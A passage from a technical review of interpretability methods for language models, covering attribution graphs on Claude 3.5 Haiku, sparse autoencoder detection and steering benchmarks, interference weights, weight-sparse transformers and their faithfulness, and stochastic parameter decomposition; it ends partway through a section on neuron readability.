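Training penalises the error in every layer along with the activity of the features. The method then has five steps:

1. Replace all the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features. The result is the replacement model. Its attention blocks work as usual, and its errors can build up from layer to layer.
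2. Choose one prompt and correct the replacement model for it. At each layer and position, add the difference between the original block's output and the imitation. Also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values in the original model.
3. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and the corrections from step 2, which are called error nodes.
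4. Prune the graph to the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
5. Edit the groups in the original model and compare the effects with what the graph predicts.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the connections between features linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is

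$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

and the input to $t$, before its threshold, is the sum of the edges that lead to it. A "Texas" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 would contribute 1.5 to a later feature, for example, and a reader could compare that directly with every other contribution.

After step 2, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt. This match is guaranteed, so it doesn't measure the quality of the features. A transcoder with no active features would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply everything. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so wherever one of them matters, the graph doesn't show what produced it.

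Running the replacement model uncorrected is a more demanding test. For an 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removes the easiest cases. Larger transcoders matched the original more often, and cross-layer transcoders did better than ordinary ones.

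### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could do this by identifying Texas and then its capital, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

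The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut alongside it. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate a group of "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. Both groups activate features that promote the word "Austin".

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

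They then took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some needed a stronger edit.

These edits might work through a route the model does not normally use, as in GPT-2, and the final answer alone would not rule that out. The effects on intermediate features make it less likely, because each inhibition weakened the features downstream of it in the graph and spared those on the parallel branch. But some of this agreement with the graph is automatic. The procedure holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. Together, the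 results are good evidence that the model's answer depends partly on a representation of Texas, and weaker evidence for the details of the graph.

Arithmetic allows a finer test because the graph for a sum can be used to predict particular digits. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one set of pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tracks the rough size of the answer and another that tracks its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two kinds of pathway but did not predict exactly what would happen when one was disrupted.

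### How often the graphs explain something

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published success cases, and they say that even for those, their account captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their diagrams are much simpler than the underlying graphs, which often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning.

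Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of edits in general. They ablated features in the original model and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to each pair, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The effects differed most in size, and this mismatch was worse with larger dictionaries.

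The cross-layer transcoder can also simplify the computation it is supposed to reveal. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders has a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each feeding the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the longer one, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it.

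Frozen attention leaves a larger gap. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features for the token after "(B)", without showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct. In a July 2025 update, Anthropic researchers introduced a way to break down attention as well.

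The model refused an obfuscated request for malware, but the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal, mainly because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Arora and colleagues avoid error nodes by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, and one public library supports small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

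### Detecting known concepts

Another way to assess features is to test whether they help with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that a dictionary containing a model's concepts should make those concepts easier to detect, especially when training examples are few or unreliable. They collected 113 data sets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page.

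For each data set, Kantamneni and colleagues recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B on the last token of every text. They picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on those features. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers on the original activations. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they selected the best method on validation data, once with the autoencoder classifiers among the options and once without, and compared the two selections on new data.

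With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 data sets, and adding this option slightly lowered average accuracy. The option brought no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. When some of the labels were wrong, autoencoder classifiers also showed no advantage over ordinary logistic regression in a direct comparison.

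On texts that differed from the training data, autoencoder classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. On French translations it scored 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase, a limit that was not apparent from its label, "mentions of living rooms".

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for features, and the choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. They had taken each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 data sets, autoencoder classifiers beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the baseline also used all the tokens, through a learned weighted average, so more than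 half of the wins had depended on limiting the baseline to the last token.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In March 2025 the team reported that ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from the training data. Probes limited to about 20 autoencoder features could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among several but gave fundamental research on them lower priority, because it no longer expected them to transform interpretability and thought other directions were more promising.

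### Steering towards known concepts

Detection tests only whether a feature contains information. Steering is closer to premise 4, since it tests whether a feature can influence what the model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both, using Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of public autoencoder features. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

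The table gives averages across both models. "Difference in means" is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights.

| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (maximum = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
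| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Most of the autoencoder's shortfall in detecting concepts came from choosing the wrong feature. Selecting features with 144 labelled examples instead of by the features' own labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, although counting words scored 0.914. Better selection did not improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than either kind of autoencoder feature, so a direction that tracks a concept well is not always good for steering.

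Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor performance to the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) support this explanation in *Steering LLMs?*, where they used a supervised procedure to select and label the features and found that autoencoders came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. The original result therefore reflects how researchers chose and labelled features as well as what the dictionaries contain. However, the improvement requires supervision, and LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original comparison.

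A plain direction also controlled the language of a model's answers better than autoencoder features did. In the CLaS-Bench benchmark, which Lamsiyah and colleagues review, the difference in mean activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same calculation on autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers of Llama 3.1 8B (20 and 25), partly because dictionaries were available for only some layers. The result favours the plain direction as a practical choice, but the difference in layers may explain part of the gap.

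Some apparent disagreements about usefulness come from different goals. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast CLaS-Bench with LangSAE, a multilingual document search system that uses autoencoder features to remove information about language, so that a query can match a document by meaning. A feature for French is the target in CLaS-Bench but a nuisance in LangSAE, so success in one task is little evidence of success in the other. The wording of a prompt can also matter. One method based on sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B raised a classification score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

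### Finding concepts nobody had labelled

Probing and steering benchmarks use concepts that somebody has already named. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, argue that this is the wrong way to test sparse autoencoders. If researchers have labelled examples of a concept, they can train a probe for it directly, and a dictionary learned without labels adds little. A dictionary is more valuable when nobody knows which concepts to look for. The paper supports this mainly by sorting published results. The negative results concern known concepts, while the positive ones include circuit tracing and using features to suggest hypotheses about large collections of text.

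This distinction explains much of the contrast between the benchmarks and the case studies, but not why studies of the same kind of task disagree. For instance, Gallifant and colleagues reported that autoencoder features work better than a model's own activations for classifying text, which is also a task with known labels. Their baseline used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two studies also differ in their data, features and classifiers, so the baseline may not fully explain the disagreement.

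Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of the kind that Peng and colleagues have in mind. One feature was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many labeled as grammatical in a standard data set. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for 25% of them. In a data set of human and AI writing, the best features responded to punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. In both cases the researchers later found the same flaw with ordinary logistic regression, for example by running the classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it was most active. The dictionary's advantage was convenience, because its features already had readable descriptions.

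Circuit tracing provides a stronger example. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the last word. Suppressing these features at the line break and adding one for "green" changed which word the model was likely to end on, while the same edit at any other token had no effect. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan ahead, or the dictionary may lack features for some of the planned words. To train a probe for planned rhymes, a researcher would first have had to think of looking for them at the line break.

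## Sparsity in the weights

The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku show that information about a rhyme is present at the line break, but not the rule that produces it. The rules are in the weights, which stay the same for every input. An attribution graph shows only which connections mattered on one prompt, so predicting what the model will do on other prompts requires understanding the weights.

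A virtual weight is the dot product that measures the direct connection between two transcoder features. Even when both features are readable, a large virtual weight may look like a rule without being one. For example, a large weight from "plural subject" to a feature that promotes "have" would look like a rule of verb agreement that applies in every sentence.

### Interference weights

Two unrelated directions in a 256-dimensional stream typically overlap by about 0.06, so nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the connection is useful to the model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary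 of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and output logits, which produced about 331 million virtual weights.

The virtual weights cannot all be independent. For instance, the direct connections from each token to each logit form a table with 16.8 million entries, but the model generates this table from two matrices with about a million parameters each, so training cannot raise one entry without changing others.

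This compromise is visible when the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", the start of a chemical name, and correctly predicts "E". The last token is "IN", and its largest direct weight is to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The path through attention scores "ely" highest, and the path through the MLP block scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because every path gives it a fairly high score, although none ranks it first.

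Turner and colleagues measure a weight's helpfulness as the average increase in loss when they remove it. Suppose a weight $w$ connects a token to logit $j$, and the model gives token $j$ a probability of $p_j$. When the input token is present, removing the weight changes the loss by

$$\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-w})\big)$$

and by an additional $w$ if $j$ is the correct next token. For a positive weight the first term is always negative. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", removing its weight improves the prediction every time.

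Helpfulness takes a lot of computation for virtual weights that don't end at a logit, so the researchers also use effectiveness, which takes less. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output, for better or worse. For a weight from a token to a logit, effectiveness is half of $w^2$ times the average of $p_j(1-p_j)$, counting tokens where the source is absent as zero. If a weight of 3 points to a token with a probability of one in a million, its effectiveness when the source is present is about 0.0000045. A weight of 1 that points to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, over 20,000 times as much. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T".

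A weight's size alone does not reliably show whether it is helpful. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text point to pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful, but the largest from a feature for the ends of French and other European words point to Arabic script. Ranking weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens lower, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

Even a helpful weight can be hard to interpret alone. One feature is active on line breaks in blocks of code, yet its direct weight from the line-break token is small, and its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies a signal that the text is code, both at line breaks and at other whitespace, and the negative weights keep the feature inactive on the other whitespace. Someone who looked only at the feature's largest positive inputs would miss the role of these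 negative weights.

Many of the virtual weights have almost no effect on the model's loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Guessing uniformly would raise it by about 4.9. But the remaining 15% still amounts to 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, made the model much worse.

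A better ranking probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, nearly half were helpful on average, and tens of percent were helpful by a statistically significant amount. Most of the helpful weights help very little. About 2.4% of the weights would supply 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still 8 million weights. The estimate also assumes that the effects of removing weights one at a time can be added together.

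The transcoder contained several polysemantic features, which may explain some of the density. These features cannot explain the connection from "IN" to "utions", because that path runs directly from a token to a logit without any learned features. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model would look sparser if described in other units, such as languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens, but nobody has found such units yet.

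### Training with most weights at zero

Another option is to prevent the unwanted connections from forming. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while holding most of the weights at exactly zero. After each update, the training procedure keeps the largest entries in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the share of weights kept falls over roughly the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can be kept again if it grows large enough to displace another. Activations are also mildly sparse, with about one in four nonzero.

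*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short note about the same work, describes the main advantage of this approach as certainty that the interactions are sparse and include no interference weights. Sparse weights also give the residual stream meaningful axes, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Each coordinate of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call a channel, might therefore be interpretable on its own.

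To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that performs it:

1. Attach a switch to every node, meaning every neuron, every attention channel, and every point where a block reads from or writes to a channel of the stream.
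2. When a switch is off, hold the node at its average activation over the training data.
3. Train the switches, without changing the weights, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on.
4. Stop at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.
5. Count the edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The nodes in the smaller circuits were also necessary for the task, since removing only those nodes sharply reduced performance.

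The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the final position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. For example, if the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens get 0, it receives 94% of the attention. The head then outputs 0.94 for a double mark or −0.94 for a single one, which determines the closing mark.

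The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand this mechanism without first choosing a task. They are less hopeful about two other circuits they worked out by hand. One determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and its six main channels have 283 edges. All three circuits were among the simplest-looking, and each took a researcher about a day to work out.

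The bracket circuit provides the best evidence that a person can understand one of these models, because it led to correct predictions about new inputs. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Over 20 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.10 and one gives 0.05. If the nested list grows to 60 tokens, its average falls to 0.03, below that of the short flat list. The researchers predicted that the model would classify long nested lists as flat, and it did, even in the full network before pruning. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the sparse model to make an error, as the circuit implied it would.

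At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes a model more readable but less capable, with smaller circuits and a higher pretraining loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives training more possible connections to choose from and leaves each neuron with fewer actual connections. This both lowers the loss and shrinks the circuits. More training data also lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. In more complex tasks, concepts still spread across several nodes that also serve other functions.

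They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", pairs of maps that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP block. The training objective penalizes differences between the dense model's output and the output of a run that starts in one model and finishes in the other. The bridges can then translate an edit to a readable channel in the sparse model into an edit to the dense model.

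In one test, the researchers took text with a double opening quotation mark and changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark. Translating this edit to the dense model made it much more likely to close with a single mark. A second edit, meant to make the model treat a line beginning with "return" like one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They show that the dense model has usable directions for the same concepts, but not whether it closes quotations by the same nine-edge circuit.

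### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

A search over thousands of switches may find a circuit that performs a task in a way the full network never does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks, but the advantage was smaller and less consistent on a third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The circuits also looked interpretable.

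However, Drori found four signs that the circuits misrepresent the models:

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "she" or "he".
- In the circuit for the real task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all tokens. In the full model, the same head attends strongly to the name.
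- Some nodes changed their roles. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.
- Circuits often failed on slightly different sentences. The researcher pruned on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the two names always had opposite genders. Many circuits simply chose the pronoun opposite to the second name. They failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right.

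Nodes that cancel each other could produce the first result. Suppose two nodes respond to female names, and one adds 2 to the logit of "when" while the other subtracts 2. In the full model they have no net effect. A circuit that keeps only the node that adds 2 predicts "when" after a female name, which the full model would not do.

Normalisation can also make pruned circuits misleadingly small. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the model's last normalisation step scales it back up, so a few nodes with small effects can determine the answer. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. Generalisation to new sentences improved in one model but got worse in another.

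Drori set the removed nodes to zero, not to their averages as Gao and colleagues had, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Averages might give more faithful circuits, Drori concedes, though the one for choosing a pronoun would have about 100 more nodes. Drori's models were also much smaller than OpenAI's. The criticism, as Drori notes, applies to the pruning procedure rather than to weight-sparse training itself. But the 16-fold reduction needs to be measured again with a procedure that rejects unfaithful circuits. The criticism affects the predictions about long lists less, because Gao and colleagues confirmed them in the full network.

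Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. In the comments on Drori's post, one reader with experience of similar experiments found the evidence about changing nodes very clear, but was surprised that replacing nodes with zeros gave smaller circuits. Another reader, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar failures and attributed them to nodes that cancel each other out. This reader proposed a stricter test, in which an optimiser searches for the combination of discarded nodes that does the most damage when switched back on. A faithful circuit should still work under most such combinations.

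### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning also ties each explanation to a task, and a weight that helps close quotations may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters anywhere in the training distribution. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe those places with a short Python function. For one weight, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

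To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function is true. If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss in this test, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

They then kept the weight only where the function is false. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If the loss rises by only 0.0001 when the weight is kept where the function is true, and by 0.0009 when it is kept where the function is false, the recovery is 90% in the first test and 10% in the second. A description passes if recovery is at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second. The function must also be false on at least half of the tokens, which rules out descriptions that apply almost everywhere.

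The table gives the percentage of nonzero MLP weights with a description that passed. "Robust" means a weight passed reliably on average over ten new samples of text. The models trained on stories are Drori's.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
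| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models widens as the test gets stricter. In Pythia-70M, about half of the variation in scores between weights came from the choice of text sample, compared with 10–15% in the sparse models. Pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the ranking of the four tested models stayed the same.

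Part of the gap comes from differences in how much each weight matters. Dense models have very few weights whose removal raises the loss by 0.0001 or more. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with an effect this large passed the robust test. When an effect is very small, noise can determine the score, so it is hard to tell whether a dense weight has no simple role or has one too weak to measure. Neither possibility would be much help to someone trying to interpret the model.

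Most of the nonzero weights failed the test even in the best model. The test could not recognise some kinds of role, because nearly all its functions depend on only one token or its immediate neighbours. None tracks whether the text is inside an open quotation, for example. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that the great majority of all parameters would count as explained if the zeros were included. This is true but reveals little about the nonzero weights, which perform all the computation.

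Some individual results add detail that an activation label would miss. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The descriptions link several of these weights to the length of the number, with different weights for one, two and three digits. Such descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what the neuron does with the result.

### Decomposing the parameters of a dense network

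Almost no single weight in a dense network passes this test, so interpreting the network's parameters requires dividing them in another way. Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, chosen so that the network needs only a few parts on any input. The parts are pieces of the original matrices and work with the original activation functions, whereas a transcoder replaces the network's layers with something of a different form.

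The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats each part as a complete set of parameters for the network. It uses attributions, which estimate each part's effect on the output, to select the parts needed for each input. It also favours parts that involve few matrices and have a simple structure within those matrices. The method needs a lot of memory because each part takes as much storage as the whole model.

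Stochastic parameter decomposition reduces the computation required by using smaller parts, called subcomponents, that each belong to one matrix. A subcomponent is the product of two vectors, so it reads the strength of one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The method tests which subcomponents are needed for an input by randomly weakening the others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers had applied the method to toy models and one layer of GPT-2 Small, but not to a full language model.

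Bushnaq and colleagues, working mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, extended the method to a whole model and made its test stricter. For each matrix $W$, they learn vectors $u_c$ and $v_c$ such that

$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top}$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. A separate network looks at each token and gives every subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. If the importance is 0, the model should give the same output at any strength from zero to full. The test replaces $W$ with

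$$W' = m_{\Delta}\Delta + \sum_c m_c\,u_c\,v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

where $m_{\Delta}$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Training penalises any difference between the outputs of the original and altered networks. It chooses some of the strengths at random, as before, and others with an optimiser that looks for the most damaging values. Further penalties keep the importances low, discourage subcomponents that many inputs need, and keep $\Delta$ small.

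Varying the unneeded subcomponents during the test, instead of always switching them off, prevents a kind of feature splitting. Suppose a matrix copies two numbers, so the input (1, 1) gives the output (1, 1). One subcomponent can copy the first number and another the second. A third could respond only when the numbers are equal and produce (1, 1) on its own. If the test always switched off the unneeded subcomponents, the third would look better because it replaces two with one. But the stricter test can switch the other two on as well, which makes the output (2, 2), so training selects against the third.

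An experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues supports this argument. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert to and from tokens. When they allowed from half to four times as many subcomponents as in their main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

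The main decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. Many had recognisable roles. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, a language model rated the subcomponents about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features.

The method also works on attention, which circuit tracing leaves unexplained because it freezes attention patterns. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had little effect. A researcher who studied one head at a time would see only parts of this mechanism.

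How faithful the decomposition is depends on the test. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 when all the subcomponents run without $\Delta$, 2.84 when the unneeded ones are randomly weakened, and 2.94 when only the needed ones run. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. When the optimiser took 20 steps to find damaging strengths, the network's output stayed somewhat similar, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ) of 0.83. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, and the predictions had almost nothing in common.

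The same strictness changes what counts as an explanation of a single prediction. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her". Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that produce this answer when everything else is off. When an optimiser chose the strengths of the rest, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included this stricter test kept 150 subcomponents. The original six are sufficient on their own but leave out subcomponents that suppress other answers, much as Drori's small circuits left out nodes that the full models rely on. Larger graphs can also be incomplete. With a graph of 160 subcomponents for "The prince lost", the optimiser could still reduce the probability of "his" from 0.51 to 0.38.

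Nobody knows how much robustness to require. If the test requires too little, explanations of separate inputs may not combine into an account of the whole model, but a test that requires too much may reject a good decomposition because the optimiser has exploited random interference in parts that the input doesn't use. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the changes that researchers are likely to make in practice. This is sensible, but it makes the standard depend on the application.

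They also tried one such change, replacing the direction written by a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. Compared with the edit, fine-tuning on ten examples caused fewer side effects in nearby text but more in other text, while fine-tuning on 947 examples caused fewer in both. The researchers chose this case because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the result is weak evidence of how often such edits would succeed.

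The advantage over transcoders is also uncertain. The decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, but it was trained on the model's final output, whereas the transcoders were trained to match each layer. With the same objective, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead, though it held up better when training and test conditions differed.

Some subcomponents still seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input matches their reading direction positively or negatively. More importantly, the graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them. Several subcomponents can feed the same MLP neuron, whose activation function combines their signals in a way the decomposition doesn't explain. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study these interactions.

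## Whether the neurons were readable all along

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries, weight-sparse training and parameter decomposition largely because they believed the neurons of an ordinary network were unreadable. During 2026, several groups used better tools and newer models to re-examine those neurons, and reported that most are readable. If these groups are right, the network already has a sparse code, and researchers may not need to learn one.

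### The case against neurons

Apart from the cat-and-car neuron, the evidence that neurons were not readable came from poor results in language models. In 2023, the median neuron in a one-layer transformer scored 0 in Jermyn's blind ratings. That year, an OpenAI project automatically labeled neurons and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Anthropic researchers had already tried to make neurons readable by design. In 2022 they introduced an activation function called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

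$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

This discourages spreading a concept over several neurons. In a layer of eight neurons, an input of 4 to one neuron and 0 to the others produces an output of about 3.5. An input of 2 to each of four neurons is a vector of the same length, but each of those neurons outputs about 0.44. In blinded ratings, the share of neurons that seemed interpretable on a quick look rose from about 35% to 60%. However, SoLU made the models perform worse until the researchers added a normalisation step after it, and that step scales weak, spread-out signals back up. The researchers suspected that some concepts were still in superposition and had only become harder to see.

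### Measuring neurons before they mix

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of neurons with dictionary features measured the neurons in the wrong place, at the MLP block's output, after the down-projection matrix $W_2$ has mixed them together. Each neuron adds a whole column of $W_2$ to that output, so a behaviour that depends on two neurons can appear to involve all 4,096 output coordinates. These coordinates are also not a privileged basis, because no activation function acts on them one at a time.

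To compare units, Arora and colleagues ranked them by their estimated effect on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the top $k$ as the circuit and held all the others at their average activations. If $d$ is the average logit difference between the right verb form and the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness score is

$$\frac{d(\text{circuit only}) - d(\text{no units})}{d(\text{full model}) - d(\text{no units})}$$

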